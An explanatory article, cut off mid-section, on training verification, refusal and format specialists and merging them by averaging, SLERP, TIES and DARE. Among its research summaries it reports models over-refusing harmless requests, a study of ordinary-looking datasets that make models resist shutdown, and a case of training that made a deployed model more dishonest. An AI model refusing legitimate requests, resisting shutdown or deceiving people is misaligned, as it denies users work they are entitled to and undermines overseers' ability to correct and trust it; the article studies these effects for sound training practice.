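# Splitting behavioural fine-tuning data into verification, refusal and format specialists, and whether the specialists can be combined

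## What does it mean to split a behavioural dataset into specialists?

A large language model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In behavioural fine-tuning, developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should act. Developers usually put all the examples into one dataset and train on it in a single run. They can instead sort the examples by the behaviour each one teaches, train a separate copy of the model on each group, and combine the copies afterwards. Each copy is called a specialist, and the model they all start from is called the base model.

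A natural first attempt is to split the data into verification, refusal and format. Verification means checking a claim, source or result before committing to an answer, and saying so when the check fails. Refusal means declining requests the model should not fulfil and answering the rest. Declining a harmless request is an error called over-refusal. Format means keeping to a required structure, length or mode of output.

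This three-way split is a design choice, and developers who train specialists have mostly divided their data differently. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, describes six specialists: code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual text and long inputs. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) uses four: mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The safety specialist in both lists is a near equivalent of refusal. Neither list has an equivalent of verification or format, though answering from retrieved documents is close to verification, and the structured function calls in tool-use data are close to format. No published experiment appears to train exactly these three specialists and combine them, so the evidence has to come from similar work like this.

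### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a completion. The prompt is everything the model receives, including system instructions and any attached documents, and the completion is the answer the developer wants. For a prompt x and completion tokens yₜ, training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is the total log-probability of the completion tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Cohere masks out the prompt tokens, so the model is trained only to predict the completion.

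SFT only ever shows the model a good answer. Preference training also shows it a bad one. The commonest simple version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. A frozen copy of the model, usually the one that SFT produced, serves as a reference. For any answer y, let

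s(y) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the reference. The loss on one example is then

−log σ( β [ s(preferred) − s(dispreferred) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method penalises drift from the reference. Both s terms are zero at the start, so the loss begins at log 2. It falls as the model shifts probability from the bad answer towards the good one, relative to where the reference stood. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

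Either kind of training can change all of the model's weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small add-on. The standard add-on is the LoRA adapter, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base. Adapters also reduce the storage needed to keep several specialists. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

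Whichever route a developer takes, subtraction isolates what the specialist learned. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this difference the task vector:

τ = θ(specialist) − θ(base)

θ is the vector of all the weights in a fixed order. Adding τ to the base weights recovers the specialist, and adding λτ with λ between 0 and 1 moves them part of the way towards it. For a LoRA specialist, the task vector in each adapted matrix is the product BA multiplied by the adapter's scaling constant.

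Task vectors from different specialists are comparable only because the specialists share a base. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging their weights blends unrelated features. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls shared initialisation the single most important condition for combining weights. Specialists can start from a model that already follows instructions, as Cohere's did, rather than from a raw pre-trained model.

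### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an electronics shop wants an assistant that checks customers' claims against a supplied document, declines to reveal one customer's data to another, and answers in valid JSON, a structured text format that software can read. One training example for each category might look like this.

| Category | Prompt contains | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
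|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A returns policy allowing 14 days for opened headphones, and a customer who opened a pair 20 days ago and believes the limit is 30 | "The policy allows 14 days for opened headphones, so this return is too late." | "Yes, you have 30 days. I'll start the refund." |
| Refusal | Order records, and a request for the address on a neighbour's order | "I can't share another customer's details. I can help with your own orders." | "That order went to 14 Elm Road." |
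| Format | An order record, and an instruction to reply only with a JSON object holding a status and a date | `{"status": "shipped", "date": "2026-12-09"}` | "Good news! Your order has shipped and should arrive on 9 December." |

SFT would use the prompt and the preferred answer. DPO would use the whole row.

Now take a prompt that needs all three behaviours. The system instruction demands a JSON object with the fields `claim_correct` and `answer`, the returns policy is attached, and the customer writes: "I opened my headphones 20 days ago and your policy gives me 30, so please refund them. My neighbour bought the same pair. Where did you deliver hers?" A good reply would be

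`{"claim_correct": false, "answer": "The policy allows 14 days for opened headphones. I can't share another customer's address."}`

The model can get most of this right and still fail in several ways. It might write a refusal in plain prose, which breaks software that requires JSON. It might produce valid JSON that contains the neighbour's address, or decline the whole message and leave the refund question unanswered. No row in the table shows a refusal inside a JSON object, and a developer who sorts examples by category has no obvious category for one.

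### One training run or several

In mixed training, the developer trains one model on every category of data, in proportions they choose. In a split, the developer trains a separate specialist on each category, starting from the same base model, and then combines the specialists. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. For the mixed run, they combined safety and general-purpose examples in a ratio of one to five. For the split, they trained one model on only safety data and another on only general-purpose data, then merged the two.

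Developers can combine the specialists in three ways. Merging blends their weights into one set without further training. Routing keeps the specialists separate and picks between them for each prompt or token, which is roughly what Morrison and colleagues did. Distillation trains a single student model to imitate the specialists. Developers also chain these methods. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a pipeline that merges several SFT models into a student and then distils reinforcement-learning specialists into it.

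### Why split, and why not

The strongest argument for splitting may be organisational. Cohere had separate teams working on separate capabilities at their own pace, against 500 evaluation metrics in total, and each team could choose its own training method and quantity of data. That freedom would matter for the shop's assistant because format and refusal suit different methods. A program can check whether JSON parses, so format training suits reinforcement learning with an automatic reward, while a good refusal is a matter of judgement, so refusal training suits preference pairs.

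Laws or contracts prevent some data from being pooled. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed for data owners in this position, such as hospitals and financial firms. Each owner trains a module locally against a frozen public model and shares only the module. The experiments used pre-training text, some of it standing in for private data, so they don't show that refusal or format behaviour is preserved when specialists are trained this way. But the shop could face the same legal obstacle, because its refusal examples might contain real account records that its outside contractors aren't allowed to see.

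A split also lets a developer revise one category and leave the others alone. When Morrison and colleagues swapped an older code specialist for a newer one, the combined model gained 16.5 points on code and lost no more than half a point in any other category. They also note that a split needs less training. If each category takes one unit of training, adding ten categories one at a time takes 10 units with a split, but 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 if every addition means retraining on everything. Two things limit these benefits for behavioural data. First, Morrison and colleagues used routing, which kept the specialists' main components separate. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that in a weight merge, adding an adapter means rebuilding the merge and disturbing the old skills again. Second, retraining is sometimes so quick that there is little reason to avoid it. The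 small multiple-choice model in *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) takes about five minutes to retrain on one consumer graphics card.

The last attraction of splitting is that nobody has to find the right mixing ratio before training starts. Testing each candidate ratio requires a training run, and *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for the best one computationally prohibitive. That paper studied mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses far more data, so this applies less to a few thousand behavioural examples. Splitting moves the search to the merging stage. Aakanksha and colleagues still had to try different blend settings for their merges, and Cohere set its merging weights by hand. A new merge takes no training, but someone has to evaluate it, and Cohere found evaluation to be the bottleneck.

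The drawback of splitting, as with the shop's combined prompt, is that no specialist is trained on examples that combine the behaviours. In *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on models of 1 to 1.6 billion parameters. They trained one LoRA adapter to summarise and another to translate, merged them, and asked for a translated summary in one pass. An AI judge passed fewer than 1% of the outputs from every merging method that used no combined examples. It passed about half of the outputs from an adapter trained directly on translated summaries. The gap was also wide for translated replies but nearly disappeared for replies in a changed tone, so some pairs of tasks combine much better than others.

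In the same study, adding a small trainable correction to the merged adapters, fitted on 10,000 combined examples, raised the pass rate on translated summaries to 65%. Training the correction without the specialists reached 63%, so the specialists added only two percentage points. *Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to stop recycling LoRA adapters, also casts doubt on combining specialists. It finds that separately trained adapters compose only when the test prompt closely matches the form of their training prompts.

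It is hard to say how much of this carries over to the shop, because larger models follow compound instructions better without any adapter, and refusing inside JSON is probably easier than summarising into Spanish. It also isn't quite an argument for mixed training. A mixed run on the table's three rows contains no JSON refusals either, though mixed training does offer an obvious place to add them.

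The other drawback is that splitting raises the number of models to test from two (the base and one trained on the mixed data) to five (the base, three specialists and their combination). Cohere also recommends merges that leave out one specialist at a time, to catch any that damages the rest. These bring the total to eight, even with only one set of merging weights.

### Measuring what survives

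The natural question about a combined model is how much of each specialist's improvement it kept. Retention puts a number on this:

retention = (combined score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

Retention of 100% means the combined model matches the specialist, 0% means it matches the base, and a negative value means it does worse than the base. In Morrison and colleagues, the starting model scored 51.3 on safety, the safety specialist 94.6 and the combined model 94.0. Retention is therefore (94.0 − 51.3) / (94.6 − 51.3) = 42.7 / 43.3, or 98.6%.

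Ilharco and colleagues report a similar-looking figure, normalised accuracy, which divides the combined model's score by the specialist's without subtracting the base model's score. By that measure, the base model would already score 54% on safety, so the two kinds of percentage belong in separate columns.

Retention becomes meaningless when a specialist barely improves on the base, because the denominator approaches zero. Khan and colleagues did not compute it for one of their five specialists for this reason. Retention also does not show where an improvement came from. Before Morrison and colleagues added the safety specialist, their combination of the other specialists scored 74.9 on safety, which would count as 54.5% retention of the safety specialist. Every specialist's training data included some general instruction data, which may account for part of the rise.

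Each retention figure also covers only one behaviour. The combined model that kept 98.6% of the safety gain scored 38.7 on chat, down from 48.9 for the starting model. The chat category includes a test of following explicit instructions about things like length and layout. The safety specialist alone scored 38.1, so most of the loss was already there before combining.

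## Are verification, refusal and format really separate behaviours?

Morrison and colleagues' safety specialist lost about ten points on chat before any merging, so the safety data had also changed chat behaviour. If this is common, the specialists' behaviours overlap even before they are merged, and developers need to know where.

### What each category teaches and how to measure it

A verification example contains a claim or question and something to check it against, such as a shop's returns policy. The model should learn to correct customers when the policy contradicts them, say so when the policy doesn't cover their case, and otherwise answer normally. The data needs many true claims, or the model could learn to contradict every customer.

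Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of verification, because it counts a lucky guess as correct and gives no credit for an honest "I don't know". Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, sorted replies to trivia questions as correct, incorrect or refused. Good verification training should turn incorrect replies into refusals and leave the correct ones alone. But trivia tests what a model remembers, and the shop's assistant has to check documents. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, came closer to that task by using support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed, plus versions that include the transcript. The model should state the complaint when there is a transcript and report that it is missing when there isn't.

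Refusal data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. The most useful harmless requests look dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?", an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). HarmBench is a common test of how models respond to harmful requests. It covers 510 harmful behaviours in seven areas, including cybercrime and harassment, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024).

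A model that refused everything would get a perfect HarmBench score, so developers pair HarmBench with a test of over-refusal. One such test, XSTest, mixes harmless prompts with dangerous lookalikes. AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford lab, lists 450 prompts and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models well. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models on OR-Bench, an alternative to XSTest, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). A sample of 21 can't rule out a moderate correlation, but the results for one model, Airavata, show why both scores matter. It refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

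Format data consists of instructions about structure or length, paired with replies that follow them. IFEval tests this behaviour with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or including a keyword. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, reports two IFEval scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. Neither score depends on whether the content is true or safe, so a reply that discloses a neighbour's address would pass a test for JSON format if the JSON were valid.

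### "I can't confirm this" and "I won't do this"

Both of these replies decline a request. A developer could file both under refusal, or move "I can't confirm this" to verification.

People find refusals hard to sort into categories. Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public fine-tuning data and defined 16 categories. Some are reasons a model should not comply, such as privacy, and others are reasons it cannot, such as missing information. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive, and 27.5% of the refusals ended up with more than one label. When four people independently labelled 501 deliberately varied refusals, all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. Many of the refusals contained no reason. Agreement on the simpler choice between "cannot" and "should not" may well be higher, since these figures include disagreements among all the categories.

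Son and colleagues looked at whether the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model. They wrote prompts in matched sets of four. In the shop's terms, one set might ask for:

- the address on an order that doesn't exist (the model lacks the knowledge)
- the address on a neighbour's order (the model shouldn't share it)
- the address on the customer's own order (a harmless match for the nonexistent order)
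- the shop's own address (a harmless match for the neighbour's order).

They kept 213 sets in which all six test models refused and answered as intended. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original instruction-tuned form and after further refusal training.

At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long vector of numbers, h. Subtracting the harmless prompt's vector from the refused prompt's vector, and averaging over all the sets, gives a direction for each kind of refusal:

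d(knowledge) = mean[ h(unknowable request) − h(its harmless match) ]

d(safety) = mean[ h(unsafe request) − h(its harmless match) ]

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The part they share accounts for 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length.

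A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would get 50%. The remaining differences were mostly in the last layers, where knowledge refusals were associated more with words about availability and safety refusals with words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. Their filter removed any prompt that even one model handled differently, so the pattern may be less clear in borderline cases.

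The paper's training runs are better evidence than shared directions that training one behaviour will change the other. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with trivia replies from the TriviaQA benchmark and harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Training | Trivia correct (%) | Trivia incorrect (%) | Trivia refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
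| Knowledge refusals only | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| Safety refusals only | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Both datasets pooled | 37.9 | 14.2 | 47.9 | 16.0 |

Knowledge training more than doubled over-refusal. Safety training nearly doubled refusals on trivia, while the error rate barely changed, so almost all the extra refusals replaced correct answers. Safety training also raised trivia refusals in Qwen and Gemma. Knowledge training raised over-refusal in Qwen but lowered it in Gemma, where it started at 82.8%.

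The models in the two single-dataset rows come closest to a verification specialist and a refusal specialist. Their over-refusal rates move in opposite directions, but both models decline more trivia questions. Merging them could therefore produce a model that says "I don't know" too often, though Son and colleagues didn't try it.

Verification also includes stating uncomfortable truths, which seems to conflict with refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny adapter on false answers and then pushed Llama-3-8B in the opposite direction. At a push strength of 3, accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the share of harmful prompts that succeeded on AdvBench, another benchmark, rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. They traced this to attention heads (components that move information between tokens) involved in both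 false answers and refusals. Gentler pushes brought little harm or benefit, and strong ones may simply damage the model. Even so, treating verification as one behaviour would be a mistake, because learning to abstain probably strengthens refusal, while learning to answer truthfully may weaken it.

On balance, "I can't confirm this" belongs with verification, because using it correctly depends on checking the evidence. The refusal specialist will still affect how often the model says it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a useful check for this effect. In its experiments, models answer harmless questions about images that may not contain the answer, and one condition adds an instruction to refuse only unsafe requests. None of the questions is unsafe, so any refusal on safety grounds must be spillover. The shop could ask its refusal specialist about harmless details missing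 from the returns policy and count the replies that cite privacy or safety.

### Where format meets the other two

The format of a refusal can affect what the model refuses, even though format looks like the easiest category to separate because JSON has nothing to do with honesty or harm. Kim and Kim rewrote the same 256 safety examples in several ways and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. When the refusals opened with a stock apology followed by a reason, the model answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Moving the apology to the end raised this to 60%, and deleting it raised it to 71%. When they deleted the apology, compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on another test. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. A developer who standardises every refusal as the same JSON string might recreate the stock apology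 in another form.

Changes to refusal sometimes seem to damage format too, but often they don't. Each edit in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) changed only the small set of weights that mattered most for refusing one type of harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edits raised HarmBench refusals from 84.5% to between 96.5% and 100%. The edit for sexual content cut prompt-level IFEval accuracy from 73.9% to 65.4%, and the health and legal edits each cut it to 68.9%. The crime and hate edits barely changed it, and on Gemma-3-4B none of the five edits moved it by more than about a point. Each result comes from a single run.

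The same work is evidence against splitting refusal further by topic. For each type of harm, Kasliwal and colleagues marked the most important 20% of the components they examined. On average, 57% of the components marked for either of two types were marked for both. For two random selections of that size, the figure would be about 11%.

Format and verification conflict when a form has no option for "unknown". Usman gave models a social-media post with 870 replies but hid the text of the replies, then asked what people thought. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a JSON form that required a sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 always declined to fill in the required form, but it declined in prose, which would break the shop's software. On the untranscribed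 tickets, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes did better by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of insufficient data and a reason.

A form that requires an invented answer is an unfair test of whether a model *can* be honest in JSON. The version that allows "insufficient evidence" is fairer, but the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of those trials. Most of them did about as badly in prose, so JSON wasn't their main problem.

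Stricter formatting can help a little. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take orders, and compared requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema (a fixed specification of the fields). For Llama-3.1-8B, enforcement cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3% without significantly changing how many orders were correct. Format instructions can also hurt, especially long ones. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o solved 56% of hard maths problems when it reasoned freely, 51% in a basic JSON mode and 40% with long JSON instructions. The loss disappeared when the model reasoned first and then formatted its answer. For the shop, this favours training examples that check the policy before starting the JSON.

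### Whether a specialist's name predicts what it does

A specialist is named for its training data, but it may behave quite differently from what its name suggests. Zou tested LoRA adapters trained on general instruction data, which developers might expect to improve IFEval scores. In the main example, IFEval accuracy instead fell from 0.250 to 0.143 at the prompt level and from 0.313 to 0.271 at the instruction level. The same adapter raised the score on a numerical reasoning test from 0.133 to 0.632, while an adapter trained for numerical reasoning reached only 0.309. Zou speculates that the instruction adapter made answers more regular, which helped the numerical scoring.

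To compare runs, Zou subtracts the gain on IFEval from the gain on the numerical test. In the main example, the difference is 0.499 − (−0.107) = 0.606. It averaged 0.511 across five seeds (repeat runs with different random settings) of Qwen3-8B, 0.667 across two seeds of Qwen3-14B, and 0.394 across two seeds of Llama-3.1-8B. In one Qwen2.5-7B run, which used a smaller learning rate and adapted only the attention layers, it was −0.040.

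These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A positive difference only shows that the numerical score improved *more* than IFEval, which could happen even if IFEval improved. The main example may also rest on very few prompts, since its prompt-level scores match 7 and 4 passes out of 28. IFBench, another strict test of checkable instructions, provides better evidence, because the instruction adapter lost between one and three points on all three models tested. Scores went up on FollowBench, which measures instruction following differently. An adapter trained on JSON would probably do better at JSON, but the shop should measure that instead of relying on the adapter's label.

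Reading the training data isn't a reliable alternative. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small datasets that look ordinary but change an unrelated behaviour, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. They found 6,575, most of which changed more than one behaviour. Of these, 72% also had their intended side effect on all five other models tested. In a study of 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers correctly named a side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and 86% for a frontier model.

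Ye and colleagues went looking for side effects, so their count can't show how often ordinary data has them. They think resistance to shutdown often appeared because fine-tuning made the model engage with prompts it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. This is relevant to the shop because format data that contains nothing harmful could erode refusals in the same way, by teaching the model to always produce an answer. They also cite a case in which business-skills training data made a deployed model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest.

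Some side effects depend on the base model's earlier training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. The documents alone produced neither habit, but models then trained to show only the duck style also started discouraging friendships. Across three characters and two models, the habit they weren't trained to show appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared in models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a similar but different habit produced that second habit in at most 10% of replies.

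The links could also form chains. When one set of documents linked habits A and B, and another linked B and C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of replies. The characters were artificial, and nobody knows how common such links are in real training data. But if the shop's base model had been trained on documents about a strict auditor who checks every claim and turns most customers away, verification training might also bring out the refusals, and testing the base model beforehand wouldn't reveal this. Each specialist therefore needs testing on all three behaviours.

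### Examples that fit more than one category

Some of the shop's most important examples have no single obvious home.

| Request | What the model has to do | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's address, with a reply in JSON | Decline inside a valid object | Refusal, format |
| "Send my order to this new address", when the record shows another customer's name | Check the record, find the mismatch and decline | Verification, refusal |
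| A delivery date in a required date field, when the record has none | Report the gap without inventing a date | Verification, format |
| Whether a neighbour has placed an order, when no record is available | Decline on privacy grounds without pretending to have checked | Verification, refusal |

The redirected order is the hardest case because nothing in the customer's message looks harmful. A refusal specialist that reacts to alarming words would miss it, and a verification specialist might detect the mismatch but still change the address.

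Describing each example before assigning it to a specialist lets the developer sort the same examples in different ways without relabelling them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a classification of refusals that separates the reason for declining from the wording. The shop could also record what the check found, whether and why the model should decline, and what format it must use.

There seems to be no published comparison of ways to handle such examples, so the case for each option is indirect. The simplest option is to assign each example to a single specialist. It would be reasonable to choose the specialist whose decision would do the most harm if wrong, so the JSON refusal and the redirected order would go to the refusal specialist.

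The drawback is that the format specialist is then trained only on forms that the model should fill in completely. Its data should at least include some fields where the right value is "unknown", like the delivery date in the table.

Another option is to give copies of the examples to both specialists. Each then learns the full behaviour, but also learns to decline. If the developer adds their task vectors, the tendency to decline could be added twice and cause over-refusal. Training on harmless counterparts should reduce this risk. For example, a customer might redirect their own order or ask for their own address in JSON.

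The developer could instead hold all of these examples out of training and use them to test whether the combined model can put together skills it learned separately. Bohdal and colleagues found that their merged adapters almost never produced a translated summary, which suggests that it often can't.

Combining the last two options looks best. The shop could train both specialists on JSON refusals about addresses, with harmless counterparts, and save JSON refusals about payment details for testing. Holding out a whole type of request matters because randomly chosen test rows would have near-copies in the training data.

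## How are specialists merged into one set of weights?

Merging needs only arithmetic on the specialists' weights, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle a weight that two specialists changed by different amounts or in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical model with only four weights, the refusal specialist might differ from the base by (0.8, −0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and the format specialist by (−0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). These differences are their task vectors. Real differences are much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

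### Averaging, adding and SLERP

Linear averaging takes a weighted average of the specialists' weights:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, with coefficients that sum to 1

Because the specialists share a base, this is the same as multiplying each task vector by its coefficient and adding the results to the base. With equal coefficients, the merged change in the example is (0.3, −0.15, 0.2, 0.25). The specialists moved the second weight in opposite directions, so their changes to it largely cancel. Adding the verification specialist would cut each coefficient from a half to a third.

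Task arithmetic removes the requirement that the coefficients sum to 1:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With two specialists, λ = 0.5 is the plain average, and λ = 1 applies both changes in full, giving (0.6, −0.3, 0.4, 0.5). Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing on held-out data. A developer can also give each specialist its own λ.

There is some theory behind averaging. If L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, Song and Zheng give the bound

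loss(midpoint) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

This bound is reassuring for specialists that stay close to their base, and so to each other. But it limits the merged model's loss relative to the *average* of the specialists' losses. If the refusal specialist is bad at JSON, the merged model can satisfy the bound and still be much worse at JSON than the format specialist.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

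θ(merged) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Ω is the angle between the two models' weight vectors, and t runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second). Averaging two equally long vectors produces a shorter one, and following the arc avoids this. SLERP normally takes two models at a time, so the shop would have to merge two specialists and then merge the result with the third.

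SLERP's arc makes almost no difference for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes are tiny compared with the base weights and the models' weight vectors therefore point in nearly the same direction. At an angle of one degree and t = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each vector by 0.50002, while averaging multiplies it by 0.5. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two specialists whose layers all had a cosine similarity above 0.99987 with the base. The merging software, mergekit, treats vectors that close as parallel, so SLERP gave practically the same model as averaging.

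Aakanksha and colleagues found that SLERP balanced safety and general performance better than linear averaging. But their SLERP merges could use a different blend at different layers, while their linear merges used the same blend throughout. This difference may explain more of SLERP's advantage than its interpolation along an arc does.

### TIES: trimming and sign election

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identify two ways that averaging loses information. A weight that matters to one specialist may have barely changed in the others, and averaging in those tiny changes shrinks it. Specialists may also move a weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. TIES has three steps:

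1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest k% of changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. **Average the changes that agree.** For each weight, take the mean of the changes with the elected sign. Zeros and changes with the other sign don't count towards the mean.

The result is multiplied by λ and added to the base. For developers with no validation data, Yadav and colleagues' default is to keep the top 20% of each task vector and set λ to 1. The example in the table keeps half of each task vector and also uses λ = 1.

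| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, trimmed | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, trimmed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Merged change | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

TIES keeps the full refusal change on the second weight and removes the format change. It leaves the fourth weight at its base value, even though both specialists had increased it, because neither increase was in the top half of its specialist's changes. TIES ranks each specialist's changes separately when trimming, so it dropped a refusal change of 0.4 but kept a format change of 0.3.

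With three specialists, the merge can discard the largest change. If the verification specialist had changed the second weight by 0.4, the total would be −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. The elected sign would be positive, so the merge would discard the refusal specialist's change of −0.6 and average the other two to get 0.35.

Choosing the right sign matters a lot. When Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of the largest 20% of changes, performance collapsed, while flipping the other 80% had little effect. When they merged specialists for 11 language tasks using signs from a model trained on all the tasks together, average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. However, taking the signs from a jointly trained model means already having that model, which leaves a developer little reason to merge.

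Later descriptions of TIES vary. The formula in Aakanksha and colleagues' paper counts the signs of the changes and ignores their sizes, so −0.6 and 0.3 tie and the second weight doesn't change. They ran their merges in mergekit, and the code may not match the printed formula. When comparing TIES results, it helps to check which rule the software applied.

### DARE: dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", prepares each task vector for another merging method. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drop each change with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p. A change δ therefore becomes

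0 with probability p, or δ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

Its expected value is (1 − p) × δ / (1 − p) = δ, the same as before. A linear layer's output is a weighted sum of its weights, so the layer's expected output stays the same too.

Suppose p = 0.5, and the random draw removes the refusal specialist's second and third changes and the format specialist's first and fourth. Doubling the remaining changes gives (1.6, 0, 0, 0.8) for refusal and (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0) for format. Their average is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4). This time the second weight moves in the format specialist's direction, but another draw could reverse the direction.

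Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90% of the changes with little loss. The changes from supervised fine-tuning were mostly within 0.002 of zero. DARE stopped working on models with further pre-training, whose changes reached about 0.03. The variance of a rescaled change suggests why:

variance = δ² p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.9, the standard deviation is three times the change. A layer adds up thousands of weights, so small random errors mostly average out. But changes 15 times larger produce 225 times the variance.

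Yu and colleagues hypothesise that DARE also reduces interference, because fewer changes land on the same weight. At p = 0.9, two specialists both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time. But the remaining changes are made ten times larger, so averaging after DARE has the same expected result as averaging without it. DARE therefore can't remove interference on average in a linear layer. Any benefit has to come from the network's nonlinear parts or from a later step such as sign election, which would have fewer conflicts to resolve. DARE-TIES applies DARE first and then sign election.

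### Singular-vector merging

TIES and DARE treat each weight as a separate number, but a layer's weights form a matrix, and its rows and columns work together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a specialist's change to one matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in the layer's output, with strength σ. Within one specialist, the u directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v directions. *Model Merging* (2026), which calls these directions task singular vectors, points out that directions from different specialists can overlap.

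The merge therefore has to separate them. For each matrix:

1. Decompose each specialist's change and keep its k strongest pieces.
2. Put all the specialists' u vectors side by side in one matrix, U, and all their v vectors in another, V.
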